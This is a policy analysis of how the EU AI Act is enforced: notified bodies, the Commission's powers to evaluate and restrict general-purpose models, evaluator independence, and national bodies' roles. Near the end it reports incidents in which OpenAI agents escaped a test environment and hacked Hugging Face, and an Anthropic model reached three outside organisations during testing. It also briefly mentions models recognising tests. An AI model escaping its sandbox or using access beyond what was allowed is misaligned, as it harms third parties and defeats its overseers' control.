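Article 75(1e) makes the AI Office responsible for the pre-market assessment of high-risk systems that it oversees and that need a third-party assessment. But the Commission must give the work to notified bodies, which member states designate to carry out such assessments. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the purpose is to enable these systems to reach the EU market.

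For example, a developer might use its own voice model to build a product that detects anger in callers to a shop's helpline. The developer applies to the Commission for an assessment. The Commission passes the job to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the developer pays that body directly. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can take the job away immediately. The product can go on sale once it has passed.

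*Annex VII* of the Act (European Commission) sets out the assessment. The notified body first examines the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, building and testing the product, and then the technical documentation. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are not good enough. Where necessary, it can get access to the training data. If everything else has proved insufficient, it can also ask for the trained model, including its parameters.

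Normally a provider chooses and pays its own notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private firms that have contracts with the companies they assess. Under Article 75(1e) the provider still pays, but the Commission assigns the work, so the provider can't choose a lenient assessor. A drawback is that the AI Office will supervise the same product after launch. If it finds a serious fault, it may have to admit that an assessment made on the Commission's behalf missed it.

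### Very few systems need this assessment

According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*, biometrics is the only one of the eight areas in Annex III where a provider may need a notified body. In the other seven, including employment and education, the provider assesses its own system, which the Act calls internal control. High-risk products under Annex I often need a notified body, but the exceptions to Article 75(1) leave those products to national authorities when they run on their maker's own model. Among the own-model systems that Article 75(1) still covers, only those in biometrics may therefore need a notified body.

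Even among biometric systems, the Act treats only three kinds as high-risk: those that identify people at a distance, those that sort people by sensitive traits, and those that infer emotions. Software that only confirms that the person holding a phone is its owner doesn't count. A provider that fully applies harmonised standards can choose internal control, so a notified body is compulsory only where the standards are missing or restricted, or where the provider hasn't fully applied them. The number of compulsory assessments could therefore fall as standards appear.

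| System | Who assesses it before sale | Who supervises the provider |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's emotion-detection product, built on its own model | A notified body acting for the Commission, unless the developer applies the standards in full and assesses itself | AI Office |
| A developer's tool for sorting job applications, built on its own model | The developer | AI Office |
| The same tool from a company that licenses the model | That company | National authority |
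| A developer's medical device, built on its own model | Usually a notified body, under the medical-device rules | National authority |
| A developer's general chatbot with no high-risk purpose | Nobody; conformity assessment does not apply | AI Office |

The four carve-outs apply only to own-model systems, so medical software inside a very large platform could, on the wording, fall to the AI Office and need an assessment under Article 75(1e). This would be odd, but such cases are probably rare. It is also unclear how the new rule applies to biometric systems that companies sell to the police. Under Article 43, a market surveillance authority (the national authority that enforces product rules) acts as the notified body for those systems, whereas under Article 75(1e) the Commission chooses the notified body.

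Article 43(6) allows the Commission to make third-party assessment more common by extending the Annex VII procedure to the other seven areas without a new law. Before doing so, it has to consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

The duties for high-risk systems have also been postponed, to 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. According to the recitals, this is because standards were late and national arrangements for supervision and assessment were slow to be set up. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore start selling an emotion-detection product in November 2027 and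 avoid an assessment as long as it does not significantly change the design.

A conformity assessment may not stay valid for long when a product is built on a general-purpose model, because developers replace their models so often. Once the duties apply, a "substantial modification" of a system that has already passed an assessment requires a new one. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance are not substantial modifications. Replacing the model with a much stronger one could easily require a new assessment. A developer that updates its model every few months might then need repeated assessments, so notified bodies would need a method they can rerun quickly.

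### Becoming a notified body

To carry out these assessments, a national evaluation body would have to become a notified body. It would usually begin with accreditation, in which a national accreditation body confirms that it is competent and impartial. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's accreditation body, report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products, for Annex VII work. What national evaluation bodies do now is closer to the work covered by EN ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories.

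Private companies have begun this process. DEKRA, a German inspection company, announced that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess biometric systems under the Act. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification group, obtained temporary accreditation from the same council in March 2026. An accredited company becomes a notified body only after a member state's notifying authority designates it and informs the Commission, although Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* describes DEKRA as the first "officially authorized" organisation.

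The designation covers only particular kinds of system. The new Annex XIV has codes for the three biometric uses and for types of technology, including one for generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models. A body that assessed the helpline product would presumably need both the emotion-recognition code and the generative AI code. A laboratory that runs hacking tests well but has never assessed emotion recognition would have to learn a different skill.

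The legal conditions in the European Commission's *Article 31* exclude several of the institutes. A notified body needs legal personality under the law of a member state. France's INESIA isn't a separate legal entity, so it can't apply, although its member LNE could. The British and American institutes can't apply either, unless the EU makes an agreement with their governments that allows it. Germany has yet to settle its institute's mandate and could still give it a suitable legal form. Institutes can't avoid the conditions by working as subcontractors, because Article 33 requires a notified body's subcontractors to meet them too.

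Independence would be a bigger problem for an institute that works the way Britain's does. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider and its competitors. Its managers and assessors may not take part directly in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk systems. The body also may not do anything that could compromise its judgement in its assessments, particularly consultancy.

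Reporting a test result isn't consultancy, but the British institute also helps developers strengthen their safeguards. If an institute in a member state helped a developer fix a voice model and later assessed an emotion-detection product built on it, the institute would be judging the effects of its own advice. A failing grade might embarrass the staff who gave that advice, and the developer could expect gentler treatment after working with the institute for months. The article refers to high-risk systems, so a lawyer could argue that advice on the underlying model is allowed, but a competitor that failed its own assessment would have good reason to object.

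LNE combines several roles in one organisation. According to its page on AI evaluation, it helps customers interpret the AI Act and choose metrics, tests robustness and security, and offers certification. LNE says that it has evaluated more than 1,500 AI systems. In LNE's *Temoignage Median Technologies Eyonis*, a medical software developer says that LNE's validation of its algorithm will ease its dealings with notified bodies. LNE can properly combine these roles while another organisation makes the final assessment. If LNE became a notified body under the Act, it couldn't properly interpret the rules for a customer and then decide whether that customer had met them. It would probably have to give up the advisory work or move it to a separate organisation.

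As a notified body, an institute would gain strong legal access to a few biometric products, but developers might stop showing it unfinished models and asking for its advice. A country that wanted a public notified body would do better to create a separate one, leaving the institute free to test models and advise developers.

### Advising the authorities that designate and accredit

A national evaluation body can help decide who becomes a notified body without becoming one itself. Accreditation bodies and notifying authorities have to judge whether an applicant can assess AI, and few of their staff are likely to have tested a large model. The evaluation body could lend them experts or devise a practical exam, for example by giving each applicant a system with known faults and counting how many the applicant finds.

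The same exam would help the Commission. Article 75(1e) allows it to withdraw work from a notified body that performs inadequately, but a poor assessment may look much like a good one on paper. An institute could repeat a sample of the body's tests and compare the results.

Notified bodies that already assess Annex I products can assess AI in these products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions, and must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. That deadline is about six months before the duties for such products begin, so the authorities can expect many applications in a short time, all from bodies whose main experience is outside AI.

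An institute that advises a notifying authority would have an interest in keeping applicants out if it planned to become a notified body itself or sold tests in competition with them. Article 28 bars notifying authorities from doing conformity assessments themselves and from selling consultancy. The ban may not cover an outside adviser, but an authority that took advice from an applicant's competitor would defeat the purpose of the rule. The institute should also stay out of cases in which it helped the applicant prepare.

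### Putting test methods into standards

A national body can influence far more products through standards than it could test itself. If a standards committee adopts the body's method for measuring how often a face-recognition system picks the wrong person, for example, every provider that follows the standard will use that method. Standards for general-purpose models could in future specify how to elicit a model's abilities or report uncertainty.

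An institute doesn't need official designation to take part in standards work, since experts join through their national standards bodies. LNE already sits on the AI commission of AFNOR, the French standards body, according to LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*. British experts can also take part, because BSI kept its membership of the European standards organisations after Brexit.

The Digital Omnibus adds to this work by requiring the Commission to request standards that would let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and the relevant product-safety law together. The Commission wants to avoid duplicate tests and paperwork, but combining the assessments won't be easy. Jacobs and colleagues found that many product-safety laws allow assessments without an audit of the company's quality management, which is central to the AI Act's own procedure. Under those laws, an assessor might examine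 a finished device thoroughly but learn little about how the company will control its AI after an update.

Standards work has its own conflicts of interest. In biometrics, a provider that fully applies harmonised standards no longer needs a notified body. A notified body that helps write those standards may therefore lose customers when they are complete, which gives it a financial reason to prefer gaps or delay. A provider has the opposite interest, in a complete standard that is easy to pass. BSI has an interest in both standards and assessment, since it is Britain's national standards body and also wants to assess biometric systems. The Act accepts this overlap because assessors know which requirements fail in practice, and Article 31 requires notified bodies to take part in standardisation, be represented in it or at least keep up with it.

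A public institute that earns nothing from certification is well placed to balance these interests, but it may favour its own methods. An institute whose test became a European standard would gain prestige, and might then be slow to admit that new models had made the test too easy. Committees can reduce this risk by asking for results from a second laboratory before adopting a method and by setting a date to review it.

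### Union AI testing support structures

The fourth channel is the most promising for a public laboratory. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". The European Commission's *Recital 152* explains that they should support enforcement and add to the member states' capacity. For their tasks, the article refers to Article 21(6) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. That law gives its testing facilities three tasks:

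- testing products at the request of market surveillance authorities, their EU network or the Commission;
- giving independent technical or scientific advice at the network's request;
- developing new techniques and methods of analysis.

The European Commission's *Article 84* adds a duty to advise the AI Board (a committee of member-state representatives), the Commission or market surveillance authorities on request. This suits the institutes well because they already develop methods and advise officials. The structure would also work for public authorities, so the developer would not choose the tester. A structure has no power of its own to enter a company or take a model, but the authorities that ask for its help do. The AI Office, for example, can order companies to give access to the systems it supervises and to explain them.

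It is less clear whether a structure could test a general-purpose model before release. The market surveillance law covers products, and Recital 152 mentions only AI systems. The article's phrase "in the area of AI" is broader and could include models. A structure would have a firmer legal basis for giving advice, since the article doesn't limit advice to systems.

Article 84 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 84*. By early December the Commission had apparently not announced a designation. INESIA's lack of legal personality might not matter, since Article 84 doesn't mention legal personality. However, testing facilities under the market surveillance law are expected to hold accreditation, which a new institute would need time to get.

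The same law allows those facilities to serve only public authorities. Article 84 gives AI structures the same tasks but does not repeat this limit, so it is uncertain whether they could also work for developers. They should not, because a laboratory that tested a product for a company and later for a market surveillance authority would have a reason to repeat its first result. A different result would cast doubt on the work it had sold. LNE would face this problem if it became a structure and kept its commercial customers. It also coordinates the French partners in three EU-backed programmes that offer small companies discounted testing. That experience would make it a strong candidate, but it would already have tested some of the products that authorities later asked about.

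The Commission can also use an institute's staff without designating the institute. Under Article 75a(7), the AI Office may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it supervise the systems it is responsible for. It may also borrow experts from national authorities that agree. Appointing individuals is quicker than creating a structure and allows the AI Office to check each person's past work for conflicts of interest. But temporary appointments will not fund a laboratory or years of work on methods.

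### Who may act as an external evaluator

Testing models for developers under the code of practice is closest to what the institutes already do, although it isn't conformity assessment. The British institute's work on GPT-5.5 looks much like the external evaluation that the code requires. Whether a government institute would qualify depends on what "independent" and "qualified" mean, and the AI Office began working on those definitions in 2026.

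In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (12 June 2026), the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on these requirements, provisionally scheduled for 15 July. It sought people who had experience of high-quality evaluations, such as attacks on safeguards or trials of how much a model helps its users, or who had written influential work on the subject. Members of its Network of Evaluators had a simpler way to apply. The network includes research institutions, companies and public bodies, according to a European Commission document, and grew out of a December 2024 workshop that more than 70 organisations attended.

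The call concerned evaluators that developers engage and excluded experts the Commission may appoint for its own compulsory evaluations, so an organisation could qualify for one role and not the other. It described evaluators as organisations "external to GPAI model providers", which is broad enough to include public institutes.

A public institute that doesn't charge developers avoids the conflict of interest of a tester who depends on them for contracts, but it has other conflicts. It may need a developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, and its government may want a domestic company to succeed. The enterprise directorate, one of the two bodies that lead INESIA, is responsible for supporting French business, so a favourable INESIA report on a model from Mistral, the leading French developer, would invite suspicion even if the work were sound. A rule that covered only payments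 and shareholdings would not address these conflicts.

The AI Office also has to decide how strict its requirements for evaluators should be. If it accepts almost anyone, a developer can hire a friendly consultant. If it requires long experience with dangerous capabilities, secure facilities and no past work for the developer, very few organisations will qualify, and more developers will be able to use the code's exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator. Public institutes could ease the shortage, since they are among the few organisations with the necessary skills. By early December the AI Office had apparently not published any requirements.

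## The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, tell the developer to take it off the EU market, and fine a developer that refuses. It has had these powers since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office carries out most of the work on its behalf. None of the national evaluation bodies has comparable powers.

Developers' duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. But the Commission did not announce the panel's appointment until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for most of the year before enforcement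 began.

### From a request for information to a fine

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and other information | It needs them to check compliance, or the scientific panel needs them for its work |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it | One of two legal grounds, and consultation of the AI Board |
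| Measures (Article 93) | Tell the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to respond |

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request for information has to state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation:

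- The AI Office wants to assess whether the developer complies with the Act, and the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- The AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks from a model in the most capable class, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

The AI Office therefore has to ask for information before it can test a model for compliance, but it can start with a test when it investigates a systemic risk.

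Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission "request" measures from developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, but it cannot switch off a model itself. It can request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and EU representatives. Oddly, Article 93 doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties to test models and reduce systemic risks. Before the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't set this condition for withdrawing a model, which is far more drastic. A court would probably still expect stronger evidence for a more drastic measure, so the Commission would be wise to evaluate a model before recalling it.

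Before a request for information, an evaluation or a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, for example about its internal tests and safeguards. During a dialogue about measures, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the case. The British institute works with developers in a similar way, but the Commission can reopen a case if the developer breaks its commitments.

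Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking the relevant rules of the Act, failing to answer a request for information or documents properly, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, or refusing it access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

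Fines take time, since the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, but each formal step, such as a new request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The developer will probably have replaced the model several times before the Commission imposes a fine. For a dangerous new model, the Commission's powers to test and restrict it therefore matter more than its power to fine.

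### How the scientific panel can raise an alarm

The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the scientific panel's 60 members, most of whom work at universities. They serve for two years. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from being employed by an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence.

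The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert". Under Article 90, it can send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground is useful when a developer hasn't acknowledged how capable its model is. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, and at least 31 of the panel's 60 members must support it.

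The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand measures. If it asks the panel for more details, the two weeks start only when it receives them. It can also close the alert without acting, so the panel can't force an evaluation. But if the model later caused harm, the Commission would find it hard to defend ignoring a majority of its own scientific advisers.

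The panel has limited ways to find out about risks. It can't test a model against the developer's wishes. One member, with the backing of at least 20, can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer, but the Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Alerts will therefore often depend on published research, or on tests members have done in their other jobs. The Commission had apparently not announced any alert by early December 2026, although it convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control.

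### What a developer has to hand over

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes how an evaluation works. It took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. For each evaluation that requires access, the Commission has to issue a decision specifying what the developer must provide, by what means and by when. The possibilities include:

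- the programming interface that customers use;
- the source code;
- the model's weights;
- the computers that host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running.

The access can match that of the developer's own employees. On paper, this goes far beyond the known voluntary agreements. For example, evaluators who inspect a model's internal state might be able to tell that it recognises a test even if its output never mentions this.

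The regulation also makes it harder for a developer to grant access formally while obstructing the evaluation. Access must be free of constraints that would seriously hamper the evaluation, which should rule out a content filter that blocks half the test questions. The Commission can set minimum speeds too, which matters because the longest cyber tests involve so much text that a slow connection could stretch a few days of testing into months.

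The regulation doesn't specifically mention the "helpful-only" versions that are useful to testers. If a developer's staff have such a version, the Commission can presumably demand it as part of employee-level access. If the developer has never made one, the text doesn't clearly require it to make one, and the evaluators might have to ask for the weights and remove the refusals themselves.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. The British institute can only ask developers to do this. Without logs, the developer can't see the test questions or work out what the Commission suspects. But developers also use logs to detect theft and misuse, so they might not notice if a hacker took over an evaluator's account while logging was off. The Commission would therefore need its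 own live monitoring.

These are maximum powers, and the Commission has to choose access appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. To check whether a chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, evaluators need only the interface, not the weights. A developer could reasonably object to a demand for full access, since every extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

### Interim measures

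An evaluation followed by a request for measures could take months. Article 5(3) of the new regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures against a developer before it opens proceedings for a fine. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one before a full investigation.

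To use the clause, the Commission would have to argue that the developer had broken a rule, even if the model was dangerous. Suppose a national body finds that a model can attack power stations, after the developer has tested it properly, reported the results and taken the precautions it considered adequate. The Commission would most likely argue that the developer had breached its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. It could often make this argument, because a missed danger suggests a poor assessment, but the developer could reply that nobody else had found the problem either.

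The legal basis is also open to challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the AI Act, which allow it to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and "procedural safeguards" for fines. A power to keep a product off the market does not obviously fall under either, and interim measures do not appear in Articles 91 to 93 or 101. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the clause only sets out how to do so quickly. It would need the same argument to fine a developer for ignoring an interim measure, because Article 101 does not list this among the grounds for a fine. A developer with a valuable launch at stake would have good reason to take the question to court.

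### Whether the powers reach a model before release

The text of the Act makes it doubtful that the Commission's powers cover models before release, although press reports, such as Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, have described them that way.

The Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Its definition of such a model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the obligations apply once a model is on the market. On the ordinary meaning of these passages, a model that a developer has finished training but is still testing in its laboratory is outside the Act, so the AI Office cannot evaluate it under Article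 92.

The interim-measures clause is the best argument that the Commission has authority over a model before it reaches the market, but it does not establish that authority. The argument is that it would be strange for the Commission to be able to keep a model off the market if it had no authority over the model before then. But the clause refers to "making available", which in EU law covers every supply of a product and not only the first, so an order to stop offering a model already on sale would fit the wording. The clause is also in an implementing regulation, which can't extend the scope of the Act it implements.

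The duty to notify is a better argument for a Commission power to test unreleased models, because it is in the Act itself. Article 52 requires a developer to tell the Commission within two weeks when a model crosses the computing threshold for systemic risk, or when the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so this duty can begin before training ends. Under Recital 114, developers should also evaluate such models before first placing them on the market. The Act clearly covers some of what happens before release, but both provisions can work without a power to test unreleased models. Notification gives the Commission time to prepare, and after the launch it can check whether the developer did its tests beforehand.

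The narrower reading is stronger, so the Commission probably can't evaluate a model that its developer is only researching and testing. This limit matters less than it may seem.

A model can be on the EU market before the public can use it, because the first supply for use in the course of a commercial activity counts, even if it is free. If a developer lets a few European banks use a model that it withholds from everyone else, it has probably placed the model on the market. National bodies would still call a test at that stage a pre-release test, but the Commission could demand access. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Claude Mythos. Lending a model to a public agency for security work may not be a commercial supply, but providing it to a European software company for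 its business probably would be.

The Commission can also ask about unreleased models indirectly. Every leading developer already sells some model in the EU and must answer questions about its compliance with the Act. The code of practice calls for signatories to describe model versions they plan to release or use, as well as those already available.

Finally, the Commission might be able to use the interim-measures clause shortly before a model's EU launch. For example, a company might have sold a new model in the United States since March and plan to launch it in the EU in May, without ever notifying the Commission that it had crossed the threshold. In April the model would no longer be just a research project, and the missing notification would look like an infringement. If there was also an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission would have a fair case for delaying the European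 launch. The case would be much weaker if the developer had followed every rule.

### Models that developers use only internally

A developer may also use a model for months without offering it to anyone. Pistillo (2026) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. He also cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Before release, a developer's staff may use a model to write software, run parts of the business or build its successor.

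Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers this, and examines two ways it could. One is to interpret "placing on the market" broadly, to include making a model available for use in the developer's own business. The Commission's guidelines lend this some support, because they list a model used for "internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. But few people would say that a company has put something on the market by using it in its own offices, and Pistillo himself doubts that the interpretation respects the natural meaning of the words.

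He finds the other route more persuasive. Employees rarely use a bare model, because the developer first builds it into a system with tools, permissions and an interface. The Act covers AI systems once they are put into service, including for a company's own use. Recital 97 treats the model itself as placed on the market when its developer integrates it into its own system and puts that system into service.

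Under the same recital, the obligations don't apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Summarising meetings would fall within this exception, but writing most of the code for a product on sale in Europe is harder to describe as inessential. A model that only does AI research is the most difficult case, because the developer can also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The developer could argue that improving AI is research, and the Commission could reply that research meant to produce a future commercial product isn't "solely" scientific.

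Geography also limits this argument, because putting a system into service means supplying it for use in the Union. The Commission could argue that an internal model meets this definition if a company's engineers in Paris use it. If only staff in San Francisco use it, the Commission would have to rely on a provision about AI systems whose output is used in the EU. A company worried about the first argument could keep the model away from its European offices.

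Pistillo's second route is therefore convincing for a model that a developer's European staff use in everyday commercial work, though no court has tested it. It is weak for a model used only for research in another country. That leaves a serious gap, because a company's most capable model may be an internal research model. The Act's general aim of controlling systemic risk can't by itself override the explicit exclusions.

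### Who can test for the Commission

The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it will often need outside help. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The office had proposed hiring another 38 people, subject to the 2027 budget. The British institute has about 100 staff and no enforcement duties.

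The new regulation gives the Commission three ways to appoint experts. It can publish an open call, and can keep the successful applicants on a standing list to choose from later without a new competition. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Or it can buy the service through the EU's ordinary procurement procedure. A standing list would be the most useful in an emergency, since it lets the Commission check applicants' security and independence before it needs their help.

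A national evaluation body couldn't be appointed through the panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity and can't delegate their work. One of its scientists could be, but without the body's laboratory and colleagues. The open call and procurement look more promising. The regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's "ownership, governance, management, personnel, or resources", which are attributes of organisations. France's LNE could apply or bid in its own name, but INESIA would have trouble signing a contract because it has no legal personality. The regulation sets no nationality rule for evaluation experts, so it doesn't exclude the British institute, although a call or tender could. But the institute depends on developers' goodwill and might not want to evaluate their models on behalf of a regulator.

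### Whether an access agreement would count against a national body

Experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. To judge this, the Commission must consider their contracts with the developer under evaluation "or any other provider" over at least the previous 12 months. A national body that tests models voluntarily will usually have such contracts. If the Commission wanted it to test a model from OpenAI, for example, the Commission would also have to consider the body's contract with Google.

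The agreement would weigh against the body but wouldn't automatically disqualify it, because the regulation only requires the Commission to take contracts into account. The rule for panel members is a sensible guide, since it excludes only contracts that could affect a person's independence. An unpaid agreement that only protects secrets and gives testers access should matter little. The Commission should worry more if the developer can veto what the body publishes, or if the body helped design the safeguards it would now test.

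The wording may cause more trouble for bodies that sell their services. LNE tests AI for paying customers, many of whom are presumably providers of AI systems. The Commission could treat all those contracts as evidence of dependence, although a small medical software company has no influence over LNE's opinion of a model from Anthropic. Such a strict reading would exclude most organisations that know how to test AI. The Commission also has to consider whether an expert has worked for it before. This is presumably meant to keep the Commission from relying on the same tester repeatedly, but it could count against the people with the most relevant experience.

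The developer can submit a written objection to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, and few objections will be that conclusive. This strict standard prevents developers from delaying an evaluation by challenging one tester after another. It also makes the Commission's judgement when appointing an expert very important.

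A body that wants to keep this option open could sign access agreements that include no payment or veto and allow it to work for regulators. Even then, developers may share less with a body that also tests for a regulator.

### How the Commission has used its powers so far

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had requested information but had not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were called "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

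In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models and how much access they give outside evaluators. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The question about evaluators could help national bodies, though they had no part in asking it, because a developer that has to describe its outside testing to a regulator has a reason to allow more of it.

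The requests became more pointed after two incidents in the summer. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but it judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists some of the questions, such as how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

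Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An open letter in Uuk's newsletter urges the Commission to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines. If the replies prove inadequate, the Commission will have grounds for a first compulsory evaluation.

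The companies' best defence is the research exemption, since both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The exemption, in Article 2(8), covers testing before a model goes on the market, so it shouldn't protect careless tests of a model that Europeans can already use. The Commission has declined to say which versions were available in the EU. If the models were still unreleased, the exemption probably applies. The Act still covers "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory and doesn't fit an accidental escape well. For unreleased models, the Commission would therefore have to show that the developers were already using them in their business in the EU, and rely on the argument about internal use, which no court has yet considered.

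## How national bodies and the European AI Office divide the work

Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The member states remain responsible for their own security, supervise most AI systems and decide who gives their governments scientific advice. When a national institute tests a leading model, therefore, no authority in its own country regulates that model under the Act. The AI Office has legal powers over the developer if the institute finds a danger, but the Act creates no formal channel between the institute and the Office.

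### What stays with the member states

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act doesn't affect the member states' competence over national security, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work. The same provision excludes AI systems that companies supply or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An institute that checks for its government whether a new model threatens the power grid therefore needs no permission from the EU, and the Commission would have difficulty forcing it to hand over secret results. However, the exclusion gives the state no power over a developer, and a commercial model remains subject to the Act even if a security agency has tested it.

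National security also covers dangers that the EU rules may miss. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out that the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market and by harm that can spread at scale, so a threat to one country's water supply might not qualify. They also want the German institute to examine specialised models, such as a genome model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Such a model may not be general-purpose, and the Commission's powers over models wouldn't then apply. These gaps are a good reason for a country to pay for its own testers even though the AI Office exists.

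Market surveillance is the member states' main enforcement job under the Act. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, national authorities can monitor AI systems remotely, obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, and intervene when a system poses a risk. But a German authority worried about ChatGPT has to turn to the AI Office, because that office supervises ChatGPT.

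Germany has spread its share of the work across existing authorities. The digital ministry said in a March speech that it was deliberately not creating a new AI "super-authority" (Bundesregierung, *Bulletin Nr. 30-1*, 2026). The Federal Network Agency announced in July that it would coordinate the system and supervise product sectors that previously had no regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The financial regulator Bafin and the federal states' media authorities continue to supervise their own sectors.

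### The formal links to the AI Office

Four provisions connect national authorities with the AI Office or its experts.

| Provision | What it provides | Whom it covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 75(1b) | A duty to help the AI Office use its powers | Authorities "involved in the application" of the Act | None |
| Article 75(2a) | A request that the AI Office investigate a system it supervises | Market surveillance authorities | Reply within four months |
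| Article 88(2) | A request that the Commission use its powers over a model | Market surveillance authorities | None |
| Article 69 | Help from members of the scientific panel | Member states, for enforcement | None |

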